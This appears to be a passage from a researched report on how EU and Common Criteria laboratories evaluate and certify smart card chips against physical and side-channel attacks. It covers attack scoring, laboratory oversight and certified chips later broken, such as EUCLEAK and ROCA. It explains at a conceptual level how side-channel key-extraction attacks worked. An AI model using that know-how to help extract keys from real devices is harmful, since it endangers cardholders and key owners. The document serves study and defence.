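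Evaluators then calculate the score twice. One calculation covers the attack as they performed it, including the points for the sample. The other estimates what the attack would require from someone without the sample. They use the lower total, since a sensible attacker would choose the easier route.

Suppose an expert uses an open sample to find a weak spot with a laser. Without it, the search would take more than four months and over a hundred chips:

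| Factor in identification | With open sample | Without open sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 |
| Samples of the product | 0 | 3 |
| Equipment | 3 | 3 |
| Open sample (sensitive) | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | 19 |

If exploitation adds 9 points in both cases, the totals are 27 and 28. The final score is 27, so the chip fails AVA_VAN.5 but would pass AVA_VAN.4. If the developer had controlled the samples only at the restricted level, the score would be 24 and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.4 too. ENISA expects the two totals to be close and asks for further analysis if they are not.

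There is one important exception to the rule that the lower score counts. Evaluators must rate the attack as not practical if all of these conditions hold:

- the attack would be not practical without the special sample
- the sample or secret is not publicly available
- the developer formally states that users of devices in the field cannot access the function that the evaluator used

The chip then passes with respect to this attack, even if the evaluator used it to recover the key in the laboratory.

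The exception matters especially for profiled attacks, including those that use deep learning, because they need a device with a known secret for training. If only a special sample has a known secret, nobody without that sample can do the training, and the guide then treats the attack as not practical. The evaluator may have shown that the chip leaks enough to reveal its key, but the certificate will not reflect this.

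The exception is reasonable if certificates are supposed to describe attackers who could exist, since an attack that depends on a tool nobody can obtain doesn't threaten a cardholder. But ENISA says attackers could obtain special samples by theft or collusion, which is why it assigns points to them. Even the most closely guarded open sample adds only 9 points under the ordinary rule, but under the exception it can turn a failing score into a high rating. The result then depends on the developer's statement about the function remaining true, and the product needs a new assessment if the developer changes it.

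An attacker may also find a substitute for the special sample in a sibling product, one already on the market that resembles the certified product but has fewer active countermeasures or more available functions. For example, a chip maker might sell a similar chip for a less sensitive use and let customers load their own keys. An attacker could train a model on that chip and use that model to attack the certified one.

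Whenever the laboratory uses a feature of an open sample, the developer must therefore analyse whether any sibling product has the same feature. If one does, the evaluators adjust the points for the sample to reflect how easily an attacker could get the sibling. If anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has publicly identified it as a substitute, they award 2 points for the work of discovering that it is one. In the laser example, this would reduce the points for the sample from 5 to 2 and the total from 27 to 24. A sibling with the same function would presumably also make it hard for the developer to claim the exception.

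ENISA is also concerned about the opposite error. If evaluators underestimate how much an open sample helped them, they may set too low a score for an attack without it and fail a product that real attackers could not break.

### Starting with the strongest attacker

Azouaoui and colleagues propose a different order of work, which they call backwards evaluation. The evaluator begins with the worst-case attacker, who has the source code or hardware description, chooses all inputs and keys, knows the random numbers and can switch off any countermeasure that the device allows to be disabled. This attacker also has practically unlimited time to model the device's leakage before attacking.

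If the attack works, the evaluator removes these advantages step by step. For example, they estimate how many more measurements the attacker would need without the source code, or without knowing the random numbers while building the model. The evaluation then gives the effort required of the strongest attacker and estimates for weaker ones.

The worst case is easier to define, which is one reason to start with it. Common Criteria evaluators aim to test against the best practical attacker, but people disagree about what is practical, and the answer changes over time. Starting with the worst case also helps evaluators model how a protected device leaks, which is the most uncertain part of an evaluation and becomes much easier when they know the keys and random numbers. They can then use simple, well-understood methods, which Azouaoui and colleagues expect to reduce both guesswork and cost.

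ENISA's rules on open samples fit poorly with this proposal. A laboratory must identify a possible attack before it can justify asking for special samples, whereas a backwards evaluation needs the samples to find the best attack.

Even with full access, an evaluator may not find the best attack. Measurement quality depends on engineering skill, and no theory shows which equipment set-up is optimal. A poor set-up adds noise, and masking, which splits each secret into shares, makes the effect of that noise grow exponentially with the number of shares. When software uses many shares, even an evaluator who knows everything may be unable to check all the relevant combinations of measurements.

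### A masked AES program

ANSSI's masked AES program, described earlier, shows how much access can matter. Detection tests found no leakage in 100,000 traces, but Bronchain and Standaert's white-box attack succeeded with fewer than 2,000. The program ran on an ordinary processor, and the measuring equipment cost only a few thousand euros. The difference came from what the attackers knew about the program.

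The program hides each value by multiplying it by one random number and adding another (both in the special arithmetic that AES uses), and it shuffles the order of its operations. Someone who looks for a simple link between power use and data has to overcome all these defences at once, and their effects multiply. For example, if each of three defences made an attack ten times harder, together they would make it a thousand times harder.

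Bronchain and Standaert used the source code to attack the defences separately. Before each encryption, the program prepares tables that depend on the multiplying number. The memory accesses in this step leaked a signal more than ten times as strong as the noise, while the signal from the main computation was about a tenth as strong as the noise. This let them recover the multiplying number completely. They also worked out the shuffled order with high probability. They then attacked the remaining defence, ordinary masking with two shares, using models built with known keys and random numbers.

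Azouaoui and colleagues then consider an attacker without these advantages. Without the source code, the attacker would probably be unable to separate the defences, and as of around 2020, machine-learning methods did not seem able to find them efficiently. Without the random numbers, building the models takes much more work. An attacker who lacks both must also search through combinations of moments in the trace to find the ones that together reveal the key.

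The two trace counts differ by a factor of more than 50, but this is only a rough measure of how much protection secrecy adds. The preliminary tests found no leak in up to 100,000 traces, so a black-box attack might need many more. The white-box attack also used more of the information in each trace. The gap in points could be modest. At the speed in one of Lomne's examples, 2,000 traces take about 40 minutes and 100,000 take about 33 hours, a difference of 4 points for time in exploitation.

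### An elliptic-curve program

Knowing the source code mattered much less for a program that used elliptic-curve cryptography on the same type of processor. Elliptic-curve programs repeatedly multiply a point on a curve by a secret number. This one used the Montgomery ladder, a method that processes the secret number bit by bit and performs the same sequence of operations whether the bit is 0 or 1, so an attacker learns nothing about the number from the running time.

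The values inside those operations still depend on the secret. The attacker knows the starting point on the curve, so they can calculate the values the processor would handle if the first bit were 0 and if it were 1. They compare both sets of predictions with the trace and choose the better match. They then know the internal state of the computation and can do the same for the next bit. Each bit involves so many values that a single trace can be enough, even though the signal is less than a fiftieth as strong as the noise.

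The original attack used 1,600 intermediate values for each bit, and about 1,000 were enough to identify a bit with high confidence. To predict them all, the attacker must know how the program multiplies, adds and reduces large numbers. Azouaoui and colleagues estimate how much of the useful leakage each part provides:

| What the attacker knows | Share of useful leakage |
|---|---|
| Multiplication method | About 46% |
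| Addition method | 3% |
| Modular reduction method | Over 50% |

An attacker without the source code can guess these methods. There are only a few natural ways to program them, many are publicly available, and the attacker can test each guess against the traces. An attacker who identified only the multiplication method would probably be unsure of some bits, but could try the remaining possibilities by computer. An attacker needs even less for one common type of digital signature, which uses a fresh secret number for each signature. Learning 4 bits of that number for each of 140 signatures is enough to calculate the signing key.

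The contrast with the AES program has more to do with countermeasures than with the type of cryptography. The elliptic-curve program had no masking, so anyone who guessed the method could predict the values it handled. The AES program concealed its values with random numbers, and an attacker had to know where and how it used those numbers. Unprotected AES is also easy to attack without source code, as the first smart card example showed. Secrecy therefore seems to help most when a product already has strong countermeasures.

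### Secrecy about the design

The AES example gives developers a reason to keep their designs secret. An attacker without the source code has to reverse engineer the program or spend far more effort on measurements. Common Criteria scoring therefore adds points when an attack requires restricted knowledge.

But secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding weaknesses. Researchers could analyse the AES program in detail because ANSSI had published it. If the source code had been secret, outsiders might have had only the reassuring result of the detection test. Azouaoui and colleagues caution that finding no leak in a closed, masked product does not necessarily mean it is secure. Whitnall and Oswald make a similar complaint about evaluation methods, arguing that public standards help good practice spread, while the schemes for high-security products keep their lists of relevant attacks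 confidential.

Access also helps evaluators explain the leaks they find. The *Evaluation Report* from VERISICC, a French research project, describes how the security company NinjaLab tested masked code on a smart card chip that let the testers load their own programs. The code computed part of PRESENT, a small cipher for devices with little computing power. Mathematicians had proved the code's masking secure under an idealised model of how chips leak. NinjaLab had the source code and could reconstruct every random number.

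The version with two shares leaked anyway. The testers traced the leak to its source by comparing the machine instructions with the timing of the power measurements, and they concluded that a fix was feasible in this case. But they could not find a general rule for avoiding such leaks without more experiments or detailed knowledge of the chip's design, so source code alone was not enough for a full explanation. They found no sensitive leakage in a version with three shares, even when they combined pairs of measurements. That result is stronger than a black-box pass because they knew which values to look for, but it covers only power use on one chip.

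Certification is a compromise in which the laboratory sees the secret design but the public does not. This works well if evaluators first use their access to find the strongest attack, and only then estimate how much harder that attack would be for an outsider. The public still has to trust that the laboratory was competent and independent, because nobody else has the access needed to repeat the tests.

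## How evaluation laboratories are accredited and supervised

Under EUCC, a national accreditation body assesses a laboratory's general competence, and a national cybersecurity authority decides whether the laboratory may work at the "high" level. The certification body reviews each evaluation, and certification bodies from other countries review that body.

### Accreditation and authorisation

Every laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories of all kinds, including those that test drinking water. Because the standard is so broad, ENISA (2025) gives accreditation bodies a document that interprets it for security evaluation. ENISA (2024) also names a supplement, ISO/IEC 23532-1, which adds to the general requirements for laboratories that use Common Criteria (CEN/CLC, 2024). Certification bodies need accreditation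 under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

Accreditation is enough for work at the "substantial" level. For the "high" level, a laboratory also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity authority. Under the European Commission's regulation, the authority must hold structured interviews and review at least one pilot evaluation. The authority can reuse evidence from an earlier authorisation, which helps laboratories that already worked under a national scheme. The authorisation covers only the product categories and protection profiles listed in it, and it can't outlast the accreditation. Renewal doesn't require another pilot. Certification bodies go through a similar process, with a pilot certification instead of a pilot evaluation.

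### What a laboratory must show

**Staff.** ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) requires evaluators to understand a chip at every level, from semiconductor physics and circuit layout to the software that runs on it. They must know enough cryptography and statistics to analyse side-channel measurements and judge random number generators. They must also be able to write test software, adapt known attacks to a particular chip and develop new ones.

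**Equipment.** A laboratory that evaluates chips must have unlimited access to the tools for these attacks and own most of them. Evaluators can rely on trained operators for bespoke machines such as a focused ion beam, but they must know enough to direct the operators. ENISA notes that an evaluator may want to use a machine in ways its operators don't expect. Laboratories that only do composite evaluations don't need bespoke equipment for physical attacks, because the evaluation of the underlying chip has already covered those. They still need equipment for side-channel and fault attacks, since the software may have to compensate for weaknesses that remain in the chip.

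A laboratory holds source code, designs and details of unfixed weaknesses from competing companies. At the "high" level, the national authority checks how the laboratory protects this information. At the "substantial" level, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, found a general lack of rules in the underlying EU law for protecting the evaluation process. They work at Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications, whose laboratory was preparing for EUCC.

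Their laboratory filled the gap with ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. The accreditation body couldn't add that standard to its own audit without an apparent conflict of interest, because accreditation bodies accredit the organisations that certify companies against it. The laboratory therefore obtained a separate certificate and combined the two sets of procedures into one management system. It also applied the same security requirements to its own premises as to the sites where developers design the products.

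The EU Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law behind EUCC, requires laboratories and certification bodies to be independent of the companies whose products they assess. It also forbids them to tie the pay of managers or assessors to the number of assessments or their results. The law does not require the laboratory and the certification body to be separate companies, so an evaluator and the person who reviews the evaluation can have the same employer. *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents* (Porres, 2024), a presentation to accreditation bodies, lists the rules for outsourcing to a laboratory in the same legal entity among the points to consider.

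### Review of each evaluation

According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), the certification body approves the scope before the evaluation begins, attends meetings and approves reports along the way.

The certification body also has a say in which attacks the laboratory leaves out. Evaluators start with a list of every attack that might apply, then use the design documents and source code to add, adapt or remove attacks. They can remove a well-known attack if the chip's countermeasures look adequate, but they must justify this and the certification body must agree. If they have doubts, the attack stays on the list. With the body's agreement, they can also drop an attack that they expect to score above the target level, and record the weakness as a residual vulnerability.

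Before issuing a certificate, the body must verify that the laboratory's report is consistent with the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. The regulation doesn't require the body to repeat any attacks, so it depends heavily on the laboratory's records.

Records are least informative when an attack fails. In Patel's example from testing network devices, an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, and the device closes the connection. The recording shows that the device rejected the attempt but not why, so the reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes. The problem is more serious in side-channel tests. If evaluators fail to recover a key, the chip may be secure, or they may have put the probe in the wrong place.

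### Checks after certification

The national authority must check at least 4% of certificates each year. It chooses them by risk, considering the type of product, the certification body and the laboratory. If it chose 4% at random each year, a certificate valid for five years would have slightly less than a one in five chance of being checked.

The certification body that issued the certificate carries out the extra review, with help from the laboratory that did the evaluation. This may work well for checking whether a product withstands newer attacks. It is less suited to catching carelessness in the original evaluation, because the same people would have to find their own mistakes.

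If a laboratory breaks the rules, the authority identifies the certificates that may be affected. It can have another laboratory re-examine the products, and the certification body then decides whether to keep or withdraw each certificate. The authority also considers whether the laboratory should keep its authorisation.

### Peer assessment

Every certification body that issues certificates at the "high" level must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. The assessment team includes at least two experts from certification bodies in different member states, each with at least two years of certification experience. The team examines the body's procedures and analyses at least two product evaluations. If the assessment covers smart cards, the team also visits the laboratories and interviews evaluators about specific attack methods.

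The body under assessment proposes the products that the team might examine, so it could leave out its weakest work. However, the list must cover its full technical scope and, for smart cards, include at least one product from each laboratory concerned.

The team grades each problem by severity. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, a group of national authorities, can then set a deadline for fixing the problems and publish a negative opinion if the body misses it. The peer assessment rules set no further penalty, but if the body no longer meets the requirements, the national authority can withdraw its authorisation.

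### Recognition in other countries

A certificate issued in one EU country is valid in all of them, so without peer assessment, developers could look for the most lenient certification body and use its certificate across the EU.

Recognition outside Europe is more limited. The global recognition arrangement, revised in 2014, generally covers evaluations only up to EAL2, so governments outside Europe have no general obligation to accept a chip's AVA_VAN.5 rating. Boswell (2012), the technical manager of a British laboratory, had already described a "retreat to EAL2" for most products other than smart cards and payment terminals in *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations*. Boswell linked the retreat to a realisation that EAL4 might mean different things for a smart card and for a larger product.

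Andrukiewicz and Krawiec report that, as of 2025, EUCC and the schemes outside Europe, which issue about half of all Common Criteria certificates, did not recognise each other's certificates. The EU can negotiate recognition agreements with other countries, but a partner country needs an independent public authority that can investigate and penalise violations. For the "high" level, it must also take part in a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment.

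### Keeping laboratories consistent

Two competent laboratories can still choose different attacks for the same chip, or give the same attack different scores. The JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), a working group that maintains the scoring table and the confidential catalogue of attacks described earlier, tries to limit these differences. It belongs to a wider smart card initiative that brings together certification bodies, laboratories, makers of chips, software and cards, and service providers.

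It also discusses examples of rated attacks, so an evaluator scoring a new laser attack can compare it with a similar one the group has already rated.

Boswell describes how a new attack becomes part of certification. Researchers first demonstrate it under ideal conditions, then make it more practical and study possible countermeasures. At this stage the certification community can do little but follow the research. Laboratories and developers later build the equipment to reproduce the attack. Once the attack is mature enough, the community agrees on an example rating for it, and developers know that their products have to withstand it. Attacks that changed expectations include power analysis and aiming a laser at the back of a chip.

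This process takes time, and a capable attacker doesn't have to wait for it. The workload also keeps growing, because the community has to review old ratings regularly and evaluators must fit more attacks into a limited period. An attack is easiest to include when its method, required conditions and countermeasures are clearly defined. Boswell remarks that most attacks aren't naturally defined this clearly.

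### Why the catalogue is confidential

A detailed catalogue of successful attacks would be useful to criminals, which is presumably the main reason it is confidential. Similarly, under EUCC, a developer that reports a vulnerability must restrict the distribution of any details about how to exploit it, and the certification body omits those details from what it sends to the national authority.

There may also be commercial reasons. JHAS members include competitors, and Boswell lists "stealing" ideas or people and damage to reputations among the risks of collaboration. A laboratory that has spent months developing an attack may be more willing to share it with a closed group than with the public.

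Confidentiality makes it harder to answer Azouaoui and colleagues' objection about the catalogue's scientific basis. Outside researchers can't compare the catalogue with the published literature and point out what is missing. They have to trust the group's members, some of whom make the products that will face the attacks it lists. Chip makers benefit from a short list, but the group also includes the organisations that bear the cost of fraud, and their interest in a thorough list provides some protection.

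### Testing without a catalogue

Evaluators of other kinds of products may have no shared catalogue of attacks. The Polish laboratory had none when it evaluated software that authorises electronic signatures made on a server. The protection profile required AVA_VAN.5, so the laboratory had to design its own attacks and show that they were demanding enough.

For the scores, it borrowed a table from CSPN, a French certification scheme for software. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec give the points for one attack, in which the evaluators set up a fake source of requests to the signing software:

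| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over one month | 7 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 11 |
| Access to the product | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised software | 2 |
| Total | | 29 |

The total exceeds 25, which puts the attack in the table's "very high" category. The evaluators had reviewed the source code for vulnerabilities, which accounts for 11 of the points. Without those 11 points, the total would be 18.

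The score is evidence that the laboratory can carry out a demanding attack, but the evaluators may have missed an easier one. A shared catalogue reduces that risk by requiring every laboratory to consider attacks that others have found. A laboratory certifying AI models at a comparable level would have a similar difficulty until specialists agreed on such a catalogue.

### Capacity, time and cost

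Few countries seem able to run the whole process. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec count eight in the European Economic Area that were technically and organisationally ready for EUCC. Poland was among the eight, with one accredited certification body and two accredited laboratories. ENISA must publish lists of all accredited and authorised bodies.

A new laboratory needs years to qualify. The Polish laboratory opened in 2019, gained accreditation in 2021 and received its information security certificate in 2023. When Andrukiewicz and Krawiec described its progress, it was still working to prove that it could evaluate smart cards or similar hardware.

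An evaluation of a smart card product at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.5 can take as little as six months, according to guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library. That requires a developer trained in Common Criteria and evaluators who already know the type of application. The guidance's theoretical schedule also assumes that the chip inside already has a certificate, enough evaluators are available to work in parallel, and every document arrives on time and needs no revision.

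Real evaluations often take longer, sometimes years, and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Attack testing is only part of the work, and Patel describes many delays unrelated to attacks. For example, a developer may define the product's boundary badly and have to redraw it, or submit documents that describe what a product is for but not how its interfaces behave. The laboratory then sends the documents back, sometimes repeatedly.

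### Who chooses and pays the laboratory

The company that sponsors an evaluation, usually the developer, selects the laboratory through a tender or by direct contact, then negotiates the price and schedule with it. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria criticised this arrangement in 2009, and Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson did so again in 2012.

Patel summarises the economic argument as a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't distinguish good products from bad ones. Here the product is the evaluation. A passport office sees the same AVA_VAN.5 label whether the laboratory searched hard for weaknesses or did just enough to satisfy the certification body. The developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so it has little reason to pay for a more thorough search, which might also cause its chip to fail the evaluation. Laboratories known to be strict may then lose business to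 lenient ones, even if nobody acts dishonestly.

Layered supervision is the main safeguard. A laboratory that does poor work risks losing its authorisation and, with it, all its business at the "high" level. It also needs the certification body's agreement to skip a well-known attack, which limits how far it can weaken an evaluation to please a customer. The shared catalogue has a similar effect because it gives every laboratory the same starting point.

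These safeguards work better against incompetence and rule-breaking than against a lack of effort. A reviewer can see that a required attack is missing from a report, but will find it much harder to see that the evaluators stopped after a week when another week would have broken the chip. If a country has only one or two authorised laboratories, its authority may also hesitate to withdraw an authorisation, since developers would have to take their products abroad.

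Smart cards have an advantage over many other products because their buyers include banks and governments, which have the expertise and motive to demand rigorous testing. Buyers can also sponsor evaluations, as the Joint Interpretation Library lists card issuers and independent customers as possible sponsors, along with developers. Someone who loses money if the chip is weak would then choose the laboratory. But that buyer would also pay the full cost of a certificate that benefits the developer and every other customer.

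## Certified products that were later broken

An AVA_VAN.5 certificate amounts to a prediction that nobody will break the chip with an attack that scores below 31 points. Outside researchers have broken several products with high-level certificates. The best-documented case is EUCLEAK, a 2024 attack that exploited a flaw evaluators had missed for 14 years in chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure chips.

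### How EUCLEAK works

The main target in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) was the YubiKey 5, a security key that people plug into a computer or phone to sign in to websites. It proves its identity by signing a challenge from the website with ECDSA, a common signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. Roche extracted the private signing key from the Infineon chip inside. An attacker who does this can make a working copy of the security key for one account.

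For each signature, ECDSA generates a fresh secret number k, derives a public number r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

Here h is a digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. The attacker can see everything except k and d, so learning k for a single signature is enough to calculate d.

The flaw was in the code that computes k⁻¹, the inverse of k. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which performs a series of divisions. For example, to invert 7 modulo 26, it divides 26 by 7, then 7 by the remainder 5, then 5 by the remainder 2, then 2 by the remainder 1. The quotients are 3, 1, 2 and 2, and anyone who knows them and the number 26 can work backwards to 7. On Infineon's chips, the time for each division depended on the numbers involved. The timing ruled out enough possible sequences of quotients for a computer to search the rest and find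 the right one.

As a countermeasure, Infineon's chip multiplied k by a random mask before inverting it, so the timing revealed only the masked number. But the mask was just 32 bits long, so an attacker can try every mask and check each resulting k against r. A standard shortcut reduces the search to roughly 2^16 steps.

### Practising on a similar card

Users cannot choose or read a private key on a YubiKey, so Roche needed another device to study the code. The Feitian A22, a cheap smart card on public sale, contained a similar Infineon chip and could run Roche's own programs with known keys. It would count as a sibling product under ENISA's scoring rules.

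The card could also verify signatures, which involves inverting a public number. Infineon's code did this without the mask because the number was not secret. Roche could therefore match known numbers to the electromagnetic signal, and built a dictionary of 179 reference patterns.

The project began in early 2022. Roche gave up in the summer of 2023 and resumed in early 2024. The attack worked on the Feitian card that March and on a YubiKey two weeks later. It used the same dictionary for both, even though the two products had different versions of the chip and library.

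Recording 200 signatures on the YubiKey took about five minutes. Roche picked the six most suitable recordings and recovered the private key from five of them. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly for matching patterns by hand, and Roche estimates that automation would cut it to less than an hour. An attacker also has to open the YubiKey's plastic case and close it again without leaving obvious damage. Roche did not develop a reliable way to do that.

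The basic equipment cost about 10,000 euros, including the computer. Roche used a better oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added about 30,000 euros, but was confident the cheaper one would have worked.

The attacker needs physical access to the device and often the victim's password, and must make separate recordings for each account. Roche advises people to keep using affected security keys because the keys still protect against phishing.

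### About 80 evaluations

Between 2010 and 2024, the vulnerable code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Most of the affected product types claimed AVA_VAN.5. The exceptions, which claimed AVA_VAN.4, were Infineon's trusted platform modules (TPMs), chips that store keys and check a computer's start-up software.

The number overstates how many independent checks took place. One laboratory, TÜViT, carried out all the evaluations, and the German cybersecurity agency BSI certified nearly all the chips. Many of the evaluations covered new versions of earlier products. If the laboratory had once judged the inversion code safe, it may have had little reason to reconsider later.

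### An illustrative score

Nobody has published an official score for EUCLEAK. The current smart card table gives the following result under one set of assumptions:

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month of actual work | 5 | Under one day, with automated analysis | 3 |
| Expertise | One expert | 5 | Proficient attacker with a script | 2 |
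| Knowledge | Public information | 0 | Public information | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Sibling product | On sale, but not publicly known as a substitute | 2 | Does not apply | 0 |
| Sum | | 15 | | 9 |

The total is 24, so the chip would fail both AVA_VAN.5 and AVA_VAN.4. The table includes no points for packaging, because Roche measured the YubiKey's chip from outside its package.

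Entries more favourable to Infineon would still not justify the AVA_VAN.5 rating. If identification took over four months and needed experts in two fields, and exploitation needed an expert and several days, the total would be 30, one point short. Less favourable entries, with the equipment rated as standard and no points for finding the sibling card, would reduce the total to 18, which is only basic.

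One attempt to reproduce EUCLEAK gives some idea of how hard the attack is to carry out without a complete script. In late 2024, a team at the security company NCC Group had two weeks to try. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how they made their own half-millimetre probe from thin cable, automated the security key's touch sensor and captured the signal from the inversion. They ran out of time before recovering a private key. The report's summary page calls this a successful replication of the attack, but the full report claims only that they captured the signal.

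If exploitation took an expert just under a month, the total in the table would rise from 24 to 29. The chip would then pass AVA_VAN.4 but still fail AVA_VAN.5.

### Infineon, BSI and the new certificates

Roche contacted Infineon, BSI, the French agency ANSSI and the affected manufacturers in April 2024. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that all its chips with the library were vulnerable. By July it had a working patch that made the mask the same length as k, and it offered Roche a patched TPM to test. Roche declined because checking the fix without the source code would have been difficult, and left the check to the evaluation laboratory.

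Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already been replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new firmware in May. Keys sold earlier cannot be updated. Swissbit, another manufacturer, rated the flaw in its own security keys at 4.9 out of 10 for severity in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), citing the specialised equipment and expertise an attacker would need.

According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI concluded that the attack did not threaten German identity cards, passports or residence permits, because those documents do not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's library. BSI later certified three TPM versions with corrected firmware, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. A spokesperson said that analysis of other products was continuing and that manufacturers would inform their own customers.

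In a later talk, Roche (2025) listed corrected library versions for the TPMs and for three of the four chip families, but none for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip. A July 2024 BSI certificate for that family, issued during the confidential disclosure period, excluded all cryptographic libraries from its scope. Roche also noted that Infineon had made no public statement.

Buyers still need to check the details of a certificate. A certificate from BSI (2025) names four optional versions of the relevant library for one group of chips. Roche lists three of them as affected and the fourth as corrected. One product could therefore contain an affected version while another, built on chips with the same certificate, contains the corrected one.

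### Earlier failures

EUCLEAK followed several other attacks on certified products, including ROCA, Minerva and TPM-FAIL. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) examine these three in *sec-certs* and describe the affected products as having high assurance levels.

**ROCA** (2017) was a flaw in how Infineon's "Fast Prime" function generated keys for RSA, an encryption and signature method whose security depends on keeping two large prime numbers secret. To save time, the function chose primes with a particular structure that let an attacker work out the private key from the public key, without touching the device.

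According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, BSI had certified the RSA key generation function as part of the library, and the certification process found no mathematical weakness. Patel points out that some of the affected chips were claimed to resist attackers with high attack potential.

**Minerva** (2019) exploited timing differences in ECDSA signatures on the Athena IDProtect smart card. The card used a separately certified library from the chip maker Atmel, with secure and fast versions of its elliptic-curve functions. The library's security target stated that the fast versions had no protection against power analysis. The card's developer had probably used them by mistake. The library behaved as documented, and the failure arose from how the certified card used it. The card's evaluators could have caught the error, because signing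 was one of the card's own functions.

**TPM-FAIL** (2019) also recovered ECDSA keys from timing, in this case from a TPM made by STMicroelectronics. The attacker measures thousands of signatures, according to STMicroelectronics' *Information on ECDSA signature generation*. The flaw appears to have been within scope, because the certificate covered the vulnerable chip and signing was one of the chip's basic functions. The company released corrected firmware, which was certified with help from the evaluation laboratory and the French certification body.

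A much simpler attack defeated a certified PIN-entry device, the terminal on which a customer types a card's PIN. Researchers cut a small hole in its case and hooked a paperclip onto an internal communication line. Patel, who takes the example from a 2012 article by Murdoch, Bond and Anderson on how certification systems fail, attributes this to evaluators not having considered such a cheap attack. The organisations that relied on the device could not check what the evaluators had considered, because the certification report was withheld from them.

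### Do higher levels mean fewer vulnerabilities?

Individual cases can't show how often certificates fail. Janovsky and colleagues studied 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria website. Their software, sec-certs, extracted text from the certification documents and compared each product's name, maker and version with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws.

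When the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates with matches, 89% of the matches were correct. The software can miss vulnerable products, and it can't determine whether a flaw lies in the part that the laboratory evaluated.

Researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, and the rest were already public, although some products may have included a fix. The most common types of flaw, such as writing data past the end of a memory area, resembled those in open-source software.

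The researchers then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between assurance levels and vulnerabilities. A negative value means that higher levels go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities:

| Measure | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

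Products certified at higher levels thus had about as many vulnerabilities as those at lower levels, but their vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, though by usual standards it is weak to moderate. It also doesn't show that evaluation made the products safer, because products at higher levels may be simpler or may attract different kinds of attackers and researchers.

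The results are even less informative about chips, because the researchers left smart cards out of these calculations. The database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities for certified smart cards, ROCA and an attack on the chip in Google's Titan security key. Janovsky and colleagues explain that the smart card industry does not report flaws mainly through the database. Public data is therefore scarcest for the products where AVA_VAN.5 matters most.

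### Why evaluators miss attacks

Patel, whose own experience was with network and server products, sorts the problems of evaluations into nine classes:

| Area | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary includes parts that nobody can document, or excludes parts that customers rely on |
| Protection profile | The product cannot meet the requirements its developer has chosen |
| Claims | The product behaves differently from its security target |
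| Evidence | Documents or test records do not support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The developer relies on code or hardware from others that it cannot fully describe |
| Test coverage | Evaluators test accessible functions more thoroughly than awkward ones |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for an exhaustive one |
| User guidance | The instructions do not lead to the configuration that the laboratory tested |
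| Later changes | The product or its settings drift away from the certified version |

Problems with protection profiles, claims, evidence and cryptography mostly delay an evaluation. The other five classes of problem can leave a buyer with a certificate that covers less than it seems to. Patel attributes seven of the nine classes to decisions that developers could have made differently, and the other two, vulnerability analysis and later changes, to limits of the evaluation model. Patel does not say how common each class is.

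**New techniques** explain ROCA fairly well, since the attack depended on new mathematical work. They only partly explain EUCLEAK. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the Euclidean algorithm, and a 2020 paper had described the algorithm as safe because no attack on it had been published. But cryptographers had long known that even partial leaks of k are dangerous, and Minerva and TPM-FAIL had drawn attention to timing leaks in ECDSA five years before EUCLEAK. STMicroelectronics says that its certified products use a different, constant-time inversion method.

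The evaluators had access to the source code, so they could have seen both the variable timing and the short mask. They more likely missed or dismissed an attack than lacked the means to find it. They may have considered the mask sufficient. Only the confidential technical reports could show whether they tested it.

**Narrow scope** matters more for some other products. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. Such an assumption can exclude the most likely attacks from the evaluation. Narrow scope doesn't explain EUCLEAK or ROCA, because the faulty code was part of the certified library.

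Reuse of earlier results helps explain how far a flaw spreads. Sec-certs linked ROCA directly to 16 certificates and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of these references may be harmless, but others mean the product contains the vulnerable component.

These links can also be hard to trace. In June 2017, an Austrian provider warned EU governments in an incident report about two products affected by ROCA. Estonia's identity card used the same library on a different chip, so the report did not alert the Estonian government. The government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could vote online with the card.

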